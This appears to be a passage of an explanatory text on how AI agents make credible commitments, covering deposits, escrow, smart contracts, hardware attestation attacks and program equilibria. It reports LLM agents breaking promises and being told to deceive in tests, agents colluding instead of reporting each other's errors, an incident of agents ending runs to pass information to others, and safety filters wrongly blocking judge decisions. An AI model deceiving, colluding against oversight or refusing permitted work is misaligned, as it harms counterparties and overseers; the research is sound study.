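A seller who trusts neither the buyer nor the buyer's agent may still believe a promise if a third party holds money that the buyer would lose by breaking it. The third party can be a person, a company or a program on a blockchain (a smart contract). If the promise is about how the agent works, the seller can use a sealed part of the computer's processor to verify the agent's software. The seller then has to trust the third party or the processor instead of the buyer.

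### How large a deposit must be

Consider again the seller who has agreed to deliver at 80 when a second buyer offers 105. Breaking the promise would bring the seller an extra 25. Suppose the seller has left a deposit d with a third party and would lose it with probability p after a breach. It does better to keep its promise if

p × d > g,

where g is the gain from breaking it, here 25. If every breach comes to light, any deposit above 25 is enough. If only half do, the deposit has to exceed 50. The condition resembles the one for lawsuits, but the first buyer doesn't have to sue, the seller can't hide the money in the meantime, and the two sides can agree on more than the 20 a court would award.

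The third party may also punish an honest seller by mistake. If that happens with probability e, the condition becomes (p − e) × d > g. With p = 0.9 and e = 0.1, the deposit must exceed 31.25. At that deposit, an honest seller would lose a little over 3 per deal on average, and would probably raise its price to cover the loss.

A deposit can also back the buyer's limit of 65, as the bet did for Schelling's house buyer. A buyer who pays a price P above the limit gains 100 − P − p × d on average. The buyer will refuse every price above 65 only if p × d is at least 35. A deposit of 20 is too small even if the buyer is certain to lose it, because the buyer would still gain 1 by paying 79.

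Breaches of a price limit are harder to detect than missed deliveries. A buyer who doesn't receive the goods will complain, but a seller who gets 65 officially and another 15 as a "handling fee" has no reason to report the extra payment. If only half of such payments are detected, the deposit has to be at least 70.

### Escrow with an arbiter

In an escrow, a third party holds the buyer's payment until the seller has delivered. The difficulty is deciding who is right when the buyer says that nothing arrived. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, analyse a design in which deposits discourage false claims, so that the arbiter rarely has to decide. With a price of 80, it works like this:

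1. The buyer pays 80 into escrow.
2. The seller sends the item.
3. If the buyer accepts it, the seller receives the 80. If not, the buyer disputes the delivery and adds a deposit.
4. The seller can give up, and the buyer gets everything back. Or the seller can contest the dispute by adding an equal deposit.
5. If the seller contests, the arbiter decides. The winner receives the 80 and its own deposit, and the loser gets nothing back.

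Suppose each deposit is 80 and the arbiter is wrong 10% of the time. A buyer who falsely disputes a delivery risks 160 and loses it nine times in ten, for an average loss of 144. That is 64 more than the 80 it would have paid by accepting the item. A seller who sent nothing and contests the dispute would win 80 one time in ten and lose 80 otherwise, so it does better to give up.

A deposit can also be too large. If the seller sent nothing but contests anyway, an honest buyer who disputes the payment has a 10% chance of losing both the 80 and the deposit. If the deposit is above 720, the buyer would do better to accept the loss of the 80 than to dispute it. If the deposit is below about 9, a false dispute would be profitable. For an error rate γ, the deposit has to lie between 80γ/(1 − γ) and 80(1 − γ)/γ. At an error rate of 40%, the range narrows to between 53 and 120, and at 50% no deposit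 works.

These figures assume that the arbiter's errors are honest. The ruling is worth 160 to each side, so a dishonest party could profitably offer a bribe of up to that amount.

### Contracts that run on a blockchain

A smart contract is a program that can hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. It runs on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together. Its creator no longer controls it after deploying it, and anyone can inspect its state at any time, as Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, point out. To back a promise with one, a principal would take these steps:

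1. It deploys a contract that states the promise and holds the deposit.
2. The rival's agent reads the code and checks that the money is there.
3. A data source tells the contract what happened, such as whether a parcel arrived.
4. The contract returns the deposit or pays it out as a penalty.

Someone could persuade or pay the third party in Schelling's bet to waive the penalty. A smart contract removes that risk, but the rival has to check that the code contains no function that lets the principal withdraw the money early or replace the rules.

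The weak point is often the data the contract acts on. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) warns that even a fully credible commitment can go wrong if its inputs don't reflect the true state of the world. A contract that pays on delivery relies on whoever reports the delivery. If one courier's data feed controls a hundred payments of 80, falsifying it could be worth up to 8,000, so the courier needs a correspondingly strong reason to be honest.

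The people who run the system can also take advantage of its users. On a blockchain, operators decide the sequence in which orders take effect, and they can see and simulate many orders before choosing. Sun and colleagues describe how operators profit by inserting their own orders just before or just after someone else's. Similarly, suppose the highest bidder in an auction pays the second-highest bid, and the bids are 100 and 60. An auctioneer who sees both can add a fake bid of 99, so the winner pays 99 instead of 60. Cryptography that hides the bids until bidding closes can prevent this.

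Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways to ensure that a system follows its rules. The system can prove each step mathematically, or others can monitor it and penalise violations. In 2023, producing such proofs made models the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 10 to 20 times slower, so most real systems relied on penalties. Penalties are a poor safeguard against violations that offer rare but very large gains. A deposit of 1,000 cannot deter someone who has found a way to take millions. Sun and colleagues cite a $20 million loss from commitments with this kind of imbalance.

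### The advantage of deploying first

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach represent a game as a tree of possible moves and a smart contract as a cut that removes some of its owner's branches. The other players can then plan as if those branches did not exist. If there is only one contract, its owner becomes a Stackelberg leader. When there are two, the first can also depend on what the second one does. Being able to deploy first is never a disadvantage in this model, because a player can always choose a contract that restricts nothing.

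One player's ability to commit through a smart contract can be a serious disadvantage for everyone else. Landis and Schwartzbach give the example of two players, one of whom has a coin. The other threatens to destroy them both unless the owner hands it over. Without a contract, the threat is empty, because carrying it out would be just as bad for the player who made it. If a contract will carry out the threat automatically, the owner does better to hand over the coin.

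In the sale between 60 and 100, a seller who deploys its contract first can commit to refusing any price below 99. The buyer then does best to pay 99 and gain 1. The seller can also deter the buyer from committing to a limit of 65. Its contract can sell at 99 if the buyer has deployed no price limit and refuse to sell at any price otherwise, so the buyer would lose the deal by committing to 65. This assumes the seller knows what the item is worth to the buyer. If it is worth only 95, the buyer won't pay 99 and the seller can't accept less.

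An escrow contract can be vulnerable too. Landis and Schwartzbach analyse a second design, for digital goods such as data files. The seller publishes a fingerprint of the file, and both sides leave a deposit. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract compares the delivered file with the fingerprint, without needing an arbiter, and whoever was wrong loses their deposit.

Suppose the price is 80, the file is worth 100 to the buyer and each deposit is 10. Before the sale begins, the seller deploys a contract that will deliver the right file only if the buyer first deploys a contract that disputes the delivery. If the buyer complies, it gets the file but loses its deposit, for a net gain of 10. If it refuses, the seller sends a wrong file, and the buyer gets its money back but gains nothing. The buyer therefore does better by disputing the delivery, even though it receives the right file.

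The seller earns nothing extra from this, so the attack would appeal mainly to someone who wants to harm the buyer. It also requires the buyer to be able to deploy a contract, because otherwise the buyer could not bind itself to a false dispute and would accept the right file when it arrived. In the simple version of this design, a deposit above 20 prevents the attack, because complying would leave the buyer worse off than no deal. No deposit is large enough to prevent it in the full version, where the seller can also submit meaningless data.

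The first design, with the arbiter, resists this attack. The arbiter might rule wrongly on a false dispute, so the seller would expect 64 rather than the 80 it would receive from an honest sale.

Landis and Schwartzbach prove that if a game is safe when several players can deploy contracts, in any order, it is also safe when fewer can. A designer can therefore test just the case in which every player can deploy them. The test is fast for two players who see each other's moves, but no practical method exists for games in general. As a result, a marketplace with many agents may have weaknesses that its designers cannot find in advance.

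Sun and colleagues expect agents to compete for the first move, for instance by flooding the network so that other agents' commitments don't get through. They also cite experiments in which one agent learned to propose contracts that left the other with almost none of the surplus.

### Binding contracts between LLM agents

The theory assumes that players calculate correctly. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM agents benefit from binding contracts. Its benchmark, CT-Bench, is a game for two agents on a 4 × 4 board of mostly red and blue squares. Both agents start in one corner and try to reach the opposite one. Entering a square uses up a chip of the same colour, but one agent has no blue chips and the other has no red ones. Reaching the goal is worth 20 points and each unused chip is worth 5. Each agent is instructed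 to maximise its own score.

An agent can promise to pay for some of the other agent's later moves, but it can refuse when payment is due. Across 80 boards, the agents broke 32% of these promises on average. Some broke them on purpose, and others had run out of chips.

The researchers then let the agents negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a program transferred the promised chips automatically, and an agent that couldn't provide them scored zero. The table shows the players' combined score as a share of the highest possible.

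| Model | Promises broken without a contract | Combined score without a contract | Combined score with a code contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94% | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Average | 32% | 0.77 | 0.89 |

Almost all of the improvement came from the three models with the lowest initial scores. Broken promises only partly explain those low scores. Llama 4 Scout broke more than half of its promises and gained nothing from contracts, while GPT-4.1 broke fewer than a quarter and gained a lot. Contracts didn't make the agents much more reliable. With a code contract in place, they made 38% fewer informal promises but still broke 29% of the ones they made.

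Natural-language contracts did worse. On the boards where each agent needed the other's chips, both agents finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a code contract and only 46% with a natural-language contract. With the natural-language contract, a separate LLM read the negotiation before each move and judged whether the agreement covered it. This judge did not cause the lower rate, since only 3 of the 1,155 moves it approved were mistakes. The two kinds of contract also covered about the same number of squares.

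The contracts covered on average only 2.6 of the four squares for which the agents needed each other's chips, so the agents had to arrange the rest during the game. They proposed 3.0 further arrangements per game with code contracts and 1.4 with natural-language contracts. When agents with a natural-language contract declined to trade, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time, even though it was not enough to get them to the goal. A precise list of what an agreement covers may make it easier for an agent to notice what is missing.

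Contracts also mattered much less in a version of the game where the agents swapped chips simultaneously. The average combined score was 0.81 without a contract and 0.84 with a code contract. A principal who can arrange a simultaneous exchange may therefore have little need for a contract.

The kind of contract affects which agent benefits. On 40 of the boards, the stronger agent could finish alone and the weaker one needed help. Code contracts raised the weaker agent's score by 68% and didn't significantly change the stronger agent's. But when the contract divided points instead of chips, the stronger agent often got most of the points. Playing as the stronger agent, GPT-4.1 negotiated a net payment of 12.9 points when both agents could see each other's position and chips, and 5.1 when they could not.

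The six models are older, and five of them played each board once per type of contract. Each model played only against a copy of itself. A real rival might be better than the model at finding loopholes, but a copy is unlikely to be. The code contracts always had correct information and an honest operator, so these results don't show how contracts perform when either is missing.

### Proving which software is running

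Deposits suit promises about things that other people can observe, such as a delivery. They are less useful to a buyer who wants to prove that its agent runs on the prompt it published. Remote attestation is meant to provide that proof. The hardware signs a statement that lets an outsider check which software it is running. The software runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change.

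IBM's *Beyond bits and bytes* describes the procedure for Intel's processors. In the sale, it could work as follows:

1. The seller's agent sends a random number, so that the buyer can't reuse an old statement.
2. The buyer's program requests a report from the processor, including a fingerprint of the program.
3. A separate protected program signs the report and returns it to the seller's agent.
4. The seller's agent checks the signature against Intel's certificates and compares the fingerprint with that of the published program.
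5. If everything matches, the seller's agent begins to negotiate or sends its confidential information.

The fingerprint identifies the program but doesn't show how it will behave, so an attested LLM may still exceed a limit in its prompt. Attesting ordinary code that blocks any payment above 65 is more useful, and Ciliberto and colleagues do much the same with their Airlock.

When the promise depends on the model's own judgement, someone has to assess the model. Leskelä discusses using a far more capable AI system as an arbitrator that would examine other systems and vouch for their commitments. Several parties could build it together so that none of them could secretly bias it. The main objection is its cost, which would have to be lower than what the parties gain from being able to trust each other. The arbitrator might also be unable to understand a large neural network, despite being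 far more capable.

Attestation also covers only one agent. If the seller refuses 65, the buyer can shut that agent down and start another with a limit of 80. To prevent this, the buyer could put its money under the control of the attested program and lock it there for a day. The seller would then know that the buyer can't spend that money on a higher offer before the deadline. The buyer might still have other money, so the lock works best when the buyer would struggle to raise more in time.

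### An agent that can prove it has forgotten

With attestation, an agent could also credibly promise to forget information. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) study what agents could gain from this ability. Their first application is a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow identified in the sale of information. A buyer wants to read a report before paying for it, but no longer needs to pay after reading it.

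An agent that can forget would allow the buyer to inspect the report first:

1. The buyer puts the price in escrow.
2. The seller checks by remote attestation that the buyer's agent will erase the report unless the buyer pays for it.
3. The seller sends the report in encrypted form, and only the attested agent can decrypt it.
4. The agent reads the report and decides whether it is worth the price.
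5. If it is, the seller receives the money and the buyer receives the report. If not, the agent erases the report and the buyer gets the money back.

The agent's decision can leak information. A buyer could tell its agent to accept only if the report names a particular company, and a refusal would reveal that the report doesn't name it. With ten such yes-or-no answers, the buyer could distinguish between 1,024 possibilities without paying. The seller should therefore limit how often the buyer can try. Schlegel and Sun point to one-time programs, which run only once and then delete their secrets.

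The same approach could help in bargaining. Each side could give an attested program its reservation price, and the program could report only whether a deal is possible, then erase both prices. Neither side could then use the other's price in a later negotiation. But as with Cognizant's arbiter, nothing forces either side to report its true reservation price.

Forgetting can even be profitable for the party that forgets. Schlegel and Sun describe a shop that sells the same product to the same customer on two days. The product is worth the same amount to the customer on both days, and that amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the customer buys on the first day and the shop remembers, it will charge them more on the second. The customer expects this and is more reluctant to buy on the first day.

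In the equilibrium they describe, the shop charges 30 on the first day, and customers who value the product at 60 or more buy it. On the second day, the shop charges those customers 60 and everyone else 30. It earns 90 from 40% of customers and 30 from another 30%, an average of 45 per customer. If the shop can prove that it will forget the customer, its best price is 50 on both days. Half of the customers then buy twice, and the shop earns an average of 50 per customer.

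The shop's promise to forget lowers customers' average gain over the two days from 32.5 to 25, so they lose more than the shop gains. In this example, customers would be better off with a shop that remembers them, even though a promise to forget may sound like a privacy measure.

Schlegel and Sun also show how forgetting can make a negotiator tougher. A rug is worth $12,000 to a buyer and $2,000 to the seller. The buyer offers $4,000, the seller asks for $10,000, and each waits for the other to give in. Normally, both hold out for a while to appear stubborn. But if the seller sees that the buyer can't remember how long the negotiation has lasted, the seller has no reason to expect waiting to wear the buyer down. In one equilibrium, the seller accepts $4,000. An AI agent restarted before every message, with no record of earlier ones, would be in a similar position to the buyer.

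### Forged attestations

All of these uses depend on hardware that its owner can't manipulate. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, a physical attack on current Intel and AMD processors. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. They also used such keys to bypass the protection on Nvidia's AI chips, which would let an attacker run an AI system unprotected while it appeared protected. Two other attacks from the same autumn, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked only on machines with an older type of memory.

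The researchers also forged an attestation for software that did not exist. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the forgery passed Intel's check at the highest trust level and a smart contract's check on a test network. A contract that releases money based on an attestation would therefore have accepted the forgery and paid out.

According to SecurityWeek, Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to withstand attacks by someone with physical access. This limitation may be acceptable to a company that rents a server from a large cloud provider and trusts the provider's staff. It is a problem for precommitment because the principal who owns the hardware may have the strongest reason to tamper with it. A seller should therefore give little weight to an attestation from a machine in the buyer's own office.

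A machine in an independent data centre is safer, but the seller has to trust the data centre. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that did not require physical access. A dishonest cloud provider could use it to read protected memory and forge attestations on AMD processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD has released updates that address it.

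The most recent physical attack, described in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), forged attestations on Intel processors and interfered with protected software on AMD ones. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, an attacker needs control of the server's software, brief physical access and a device that costs less than $200, and a simple software update cannot fix the problem.

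A rival can verify a genuine attestation and still end up dealing with a different machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the connections that carry attestations. An attacker could let a client verify a legitimate machine and then redirect the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven methods of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. A seller could thus check a machine that would erase a confidential report, then send the report to one that keeps it.

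Forging an attestation is rarely worthwhile for a single small purchase, but an attacker can reuse a stolen key. An attacker who reads 1,000 reports priced at 15 each without paying saves 15,000, far more than the device costs. A deposit could still deter this, but it would have to exceed 150,000 if sellers have only a one-in-ten chance of discovering the forgery.

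## Commitments that depend on what the other agent does

Suppose the agents of two firms, A and B, agree to swap market data. Each can send real data or junk, and neither sees what the other sent until the swap is over. A firm that sends junk and receives real data gains most, because it keeps its own data to itself. The table shows each firm's gain, with A's first.

| | B sends real data | B sends junk |
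|---|---|---|
| A sends real data | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A sends junk | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which sending real data counts as cooperating and sending junk counts as defecting. Each agent earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and earn 1 each, although they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

In a prisoner's dilemma, if A binds its agent to cooperate, B still earns more by defecting, and A gets 0 instead of 1. The visible limit of 65 could lower the sale price because it changed the seller's best choice, but here B's best choice is to defect whatever fixed action A commits to. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no one-sided commitment to a fixed action leads to mutual cooperation in this game.

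A conditional commitment makes one side's action depend on what the other side does or has committed to. For example, A could promise to send real data only if B's agent is bound to do the same. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) warns that such commitments are usually much harder for one side to construct alone, probably because they require more complex behaviour. Most of those in use today need the consent of several parties, as an ordinary contract does.

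### An AI that cannot defect

An unconditional promise to cooperate can still benefit whoever makes it if some of the people they meet would like to cooperate too. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) model a population whose members meet at random and play the game above once. Selfish people care only about the payoffs in the table. Conditional cooperators get an extra benefit from mutual cooperation. If that benefit is 3, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to them, which is more than the 5 they would get by cheating. Nobody can see which type their partner is.

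Without AI, a conditional cooperator who expects a partner to cooperate with probability q gets 6q on average by cooperating and 5q + (1 − q) by defecting, so cooperating is better only if q is above one half. Selfish people never cooperate, so everyone defects if conditional cooperators make up less than half of the population.

Now each person chooses one of two AI agents. The "moral" AI can only cooperate, while the unconstrained AI can do either. Both sides see the other's choice of AI before they play. Suppose nobody uses the moral AI yet, and let x be the share of conditional cooperators. The first conditional cooperator to adopt it gets 6 when matched with another, who cooperates after seeing that the AI can't defect. Selfish partners defect and leave the adopter with 0. The adopter's average payoff is 6x, compared with 1 from mutual defection, so adopting is better if x is above one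 sixth. The moral AI lowers the threshold for cooperation from one half to one sixth.

Selfish people also see the constraint and take advantage of it. If a third of the population are conditional cooperators, 60% of them use the moral AI in equilibrium. The other 40% keep the unconstrained AI, cooperate with users of the moral AI and defect against everyone else. Counting only the payoffs in the table, conditional cooperators earn 1.16 on average and selfish people earn 1.8. Everyone would have earned 1 without AI, so both groups gain, but selfish people gain five times as much.

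Ao and Wu assume that the type with higher payoffs becomes more common over time. The share of conditional cooperators then falls from a third towards a sixth, use of the moral AI falls to zero, and cooperation ends up no higher than it was before. The result is purely theoretical, and whether it applies to firms depends on whether firms that cheat drive out or convert the others.

People stop using the moral AI once the share of conditional cooperators drops to a threshold. If each person notices the partner's AI only with probability ρ, that threshold rises to 1/(6ρ), provided ρ is above one third. It rises because a constraint that the partner doesn't notice exposes its user without earning any cooperation. At ρ = 0.5, the threshold is one third. Poor visibility therefore makes the moral AI less useful but leaves more cooperators in the population.

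Occasional failures of the constraint have the opposite effect. Suppose users can bypass it with a small probability ε, and partners know ε but can't see when a bypass happens. Partners who like to cooperate still do so, and the user sometimes gets the chance to defect. The threshold becomes (1 − ε)/(6 − 2ε), which is 0.155 for ε = 0.1. A constraint that occasionally fails is thus more attractive than a perfect one, and selection against cooperators lasts longer. In this example, the result holds only if ε is below one third.

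A right to refuse can remove the exposure. Suppose either side can decline to play after seeing the other's AI, and both then get a fixed payoff between 0 and 3. In one equilibrium, everyone uses the moral AI and declines to play with anyone who doesn't. Even selfish people use it, because they would otherwise find no partners, and everyone earns 3. In other equilibria, however, selfish people still earn more. If the fixed payoff is 2, such equilibria exist whenever conditional cooperators make up more than a third of the population. If it is 0.5, they can exist when that share is one twelfth. Without the right to refuse, nobody would use the moral AI at that share.

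A principal whose agent cannot cheat should therefore let it refuse to deal with agents that can. To do that, the agent has to know which agents can cheat. Ao and Wu mention the Agent2Agent protocol, under which an agent publishes a card listing its provider, version and capabilities, but the card does not yet certify what the agent is unable to do.

### Programs that match each other's code

An agent that deals only with agents that can't defect is making a simple conditional commitment. Programs can make more precise commitments if each can read the other's source code before it acts. A program equilibrium is a pair of such programs in which neither side gains by submitting a different program.

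Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes his program for the prisoner's dilemma, which compares the other program's code with its own. It cooperates if they are identical and defects if they are not. If A and B both submit it, both earn 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B earns at most 1, so B has no reason to switch.

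The program doesn't need to understand the code to compare the two texts, but the comparison is brittle. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls this program CliqueBot and stresses that the texts must match byte for byte. An extra space or a renamed variable makes both programs defect, so two firms that separately wrote equally fair programs would earn 1 each.

A more flexible rule is to cooperate if the other program would cooperate in return. But when both sides use this rule, each choice depends on the other, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection satisfy the rule. Researchers have found two ways to resolve this ambiguity, one based on proofs and one on simulation.

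### Cooperation through proof

FairBot is a program that cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. No other program can defect while FairBot cooperates, as long as FairBot's proof system proves only true statements.

Two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Under this theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*). For the FairBots, P is the statement that both cooperate.

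1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. Each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so P would be true.
3. The proof system can follow this reasoning by examining the two programs, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, it can prove P.
5. Both FairBots find this proof and cooperate.

The two programs don't have to be identical for this to work. A real program can only search for proofs up to some length, but Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that the result still holds if the limit is high enough.

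A program's default action when it finds no proof can decide the outcome. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) paired a program that defects unless it can prove the other will cooperate with one that cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so by symmetry the two must take opposite actions. The first program never cooperates with a program that defects, so it must be the one that defects. It earns 5, and the second cooperates and earns 0.

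Proof search is far from practical. Duclaux and colleagues proved how these programs would behave instead of running them, because the searches would take too long. The proofs took about 159,000 lines of Lean, most of which LLM agents wrote over about two months. Some pairings remain undecided because they depend on an open problem about the length of certain proofs. The programs were also short and written for the study, whereas a rival could deliberately write one that is hard to analyse.

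### Cooperation through simulation

A program can also run its opponent's program to see what the opponent will do. If both programs did this, each would simulate the other simulating it, and neither would finish. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes a program that avoids this by cooperating with a small probability e without running its opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program and copies the result.

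When two copies meet, the chain of simulations continues until one copy cooperates outright. The copy simulating it then cooperates too, and so on back up the chain, so both programs always cooperate. If e is 0.1, the chain takes nine simulations on average.

A program that always defects can exploit only the outright cooperation. It gets 5 with probability e and 1 otherwise, for an average of

5e + (1 − e) = 1 + 4e.

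This is below the 3 from mutual cooperation whenever e is below one half. At e = 0.1 the defector gets 1.4.

A subtler opponent could defect only occasionally. At e = 0.4, a program that defects at random one time in ten earns about 3.01, slightly more than an honest one, because a simulation of it usually shows cooperation. With these payoffs, e must be at most one third to make every such mixture unprofitable. A smaller e is safer but makes the simulations longer.

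Oesterheld also proved that this program cooperates with the proof-based FairBot, and that the two programs form an equilibrium. Firms can therefore choose different designs and still cooperate, which CliqueBot does not allow.

The method can also reproduce strategies from repeated games. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that the program can treat a simulation as the previous round and respond to it by any rule, while the outright action serves as the first round. With three players, however, the method may never finish, because each program has to simulate two others. If e = 0.1, every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, so their number can grow without limit. DiGiovanni and Clifton constructed a version that also ends with three or more players.

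### Too many possible agreements

Conditional commitments can support many outcomes besides equal cooperation. According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), Kalai and colleagues (2010) proved a folk theorem for them, a type of result that economists first established for repeated games. It says that any combination of payoffs can be an equilibrium if

- the players can reach it together, by randomising jointly if necessary, and
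- each player gets at least what it could secure while the others punish it.

In the data swap, the other side can hold a firm down to 1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation, which gives each firm 3, meets both conditions, but so do mutual defection and many unequal outcomes. Suppose A's program cooperates half the time if B's program always cooperates, and always defects otherwise. If B accepts, A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. B would get only 1 by refusing, so it does better to accept. A could demand an average of almost 4.33, and B would still do better to accept.

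The folk theorem doesn't determine which of these outcomes will occur. Conditional commitments remove the temptation to cheat, but A and B still have to agree on how to divide the gain, just as the buyer and seller have to agree on a price between 60 and 100. If each submits a program that accepts only that agent's preferred division, both programs may defect. Programs need additional rules to avoid this kind of bargaining failure.

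### LLMs that read each other's programs

Reading a program with an LLM takes much less compute than searching for proofs, but the LLM can be wrong. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested twelve models on 239 strategies that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict from the code whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and class names removed, and still 84% of the time with all names in the code replaced by meaningless strings. Strategies that made random choices were harder to predict.

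An accuracy of 88% could be good enough for cooperation. Suppose each of two programs cooperates whenever it judges the other to be cooperative, and each judgement has an independent 12% chance of being wrong. Each program earns 2.87 on average, whereas a program that always defects would earn 1.48 against either of them. The defector would have to fool its opponent about 47% of the time to earn more than 2.87. But nobody wrote the 239 strategies to mislead a reader, and a rival might write one that does.

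The open-weight model Kimi-K2 wrote the programs for both sides in the researchers' matches between programs that read each other's code. The payoffs were the same as in the data swap. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, the agents could read the opponent's program from the previous stage before writing new programs, which then played ten rounds. One type of agent was told only to maximise its payoff. A second type was also told to avoid deception, and a third was told to deceive where that helped. The researchers ran each pairing ten times.

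Agents of all three types generally did best against the honest type, which avoided deception. The other two types exploited it only moderately, and agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. When the researchers used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types spread, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the initial mix. In a second game, where players collected coins on a grid, agents told only to maximise their payoff took over from every initial mix.

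The agents' programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less in later stages. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and mostly responded to the opponent's earlier moves. Because each program played ten rounds, it could reward and punish the opponent without reading its code. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether LLMs would cooperate in a one-off exchange, where an agent can respond to its opponent only by reading the code.

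### Strategies written in prose

An LLM can also read a strategy written in ordinary language, so firms would not need to publish code. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, tested nine such strategies, each in a short document. In every round, one strategy controlled 60 units of money and could keep them all or split them equally with the other. An LLM read both documents and decided what the controlling strategy required. Each strategy met all nine, including itself, in both roles, for 81 decisions.

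The main judge was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with it on 79 decisions and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 78, so the documents were fairly clear. However, safety filters mistakenly blocked eight of Fable 5's decisions, so an older Claude model made them instead.

Glass scored the money on a logarithmic scale, on which going from 0 to 30 is worth about five times as much as going from 30 to 60. The last column of the table instead shows the total money from the same decisions.

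| Strategy | Rule | Glass's score | Money received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share with those who would share with it | 59.1 | 540 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but not with those who share with everyone | 59.0 | 660 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 | 600 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.1 | 420 |
| Selfish | Never share | 40.4 | 570 |

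By Glass's score, the top three strategies are all conditional, and Selfish comes last. When the score is plain money, Selfish comes third, ahead of Mirror. Scored this way, each round has a fixed total of 60, so sharing creates no surplus. A firm that values money roughly in proportion to its amount should not expect Glass's ranking to hold unless cooperation produces a gain, as it does in the data swap.

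The tournament also shows how a judge can settle the circular case. When two copies of Mirror met, their documents were consistent with either both sharing or both taking, and the LLM judge chose sharing. Glass attributes this to the judge's disposition, not to the strategy. Two firms that rely on such documents therefore also have to agree on the judge.

Even among conditional strategies, more than one outcome is possible. Glass simulated populations from 2,000 random starting points, strongly favouring strategies that scored well. About 80% ended with Mirror, Cooperation coalition and a similar strategy, and strategies that always shared died out. In the other 20%, Chivalry survived and protected the strategies that always shared. The two groups punish each other because Chivalry takes from any agent that would exploit a generous partner, as Cooperation coalition does.

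### When transparency leads to collusion

Cooperation between agents can harm others. If A and B are sellers, cooperating might mean keeping prices high. If A's agent is supposed to check the work of B's agent, cooperating might mean not reporting errors. Duclaux and colleagues therefore treat mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as a model of collusion. They cite reports on a 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which some agents ended their own runs to get information for others.

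The researchers studied eight simple programs, including the one that defects unless it can prove that the other program will cooperate. When the programs had full access to each other's code, there were several equilibria, including one in which both sides always defected. But when they simulated populations in which successful programs spread, every population ended in full cooperation. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, the proof-based program had a probability of at least one ninth.

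The researchers then gave the programs only partial information about their opponent's identity. Transparency measured how much information a program had, from 0 for none to 1 for certainty about which of the eight it faced. A second setting, caution, was how sure a program had to be that its opponent was a suitable partner before it cooperated. With caution at 0.8 and transparency at 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. When transparency rose to 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it.

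The transparency threshold depends on how cautious the programs are and on the kind of information they have. With caution at 0.5, it was 0.14 for information about how programs behaved and 0.07 for information about how similar their code was. Programs that had to be certain needed full transparency. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled through partial cooperation.

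The sharp threshold may result from having only eight programs. It also depends on how one resolves the undecided pairings. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold. The experiment didn't include LLMs, but it still gives a principal a reason to be careful about who can read its agent's code. A firm that wants two agents to check each other should limit what they can learn about each other, and customers have a reason to worry when competing sellers' agents can read each other's code.

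### Whether anyone can read a neural agent

All of these programs are short, and a rival can't read an LLM's weights in the same way. Lin and colleagues call this a representational bottleneck and point out that very different weights can produce the same behaviour. They propose that agents write their strategies as source code, which a rival LLM can read.

Even ordinary code can be hard to use. Glass recounts a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three entries ignored the code and played at random.

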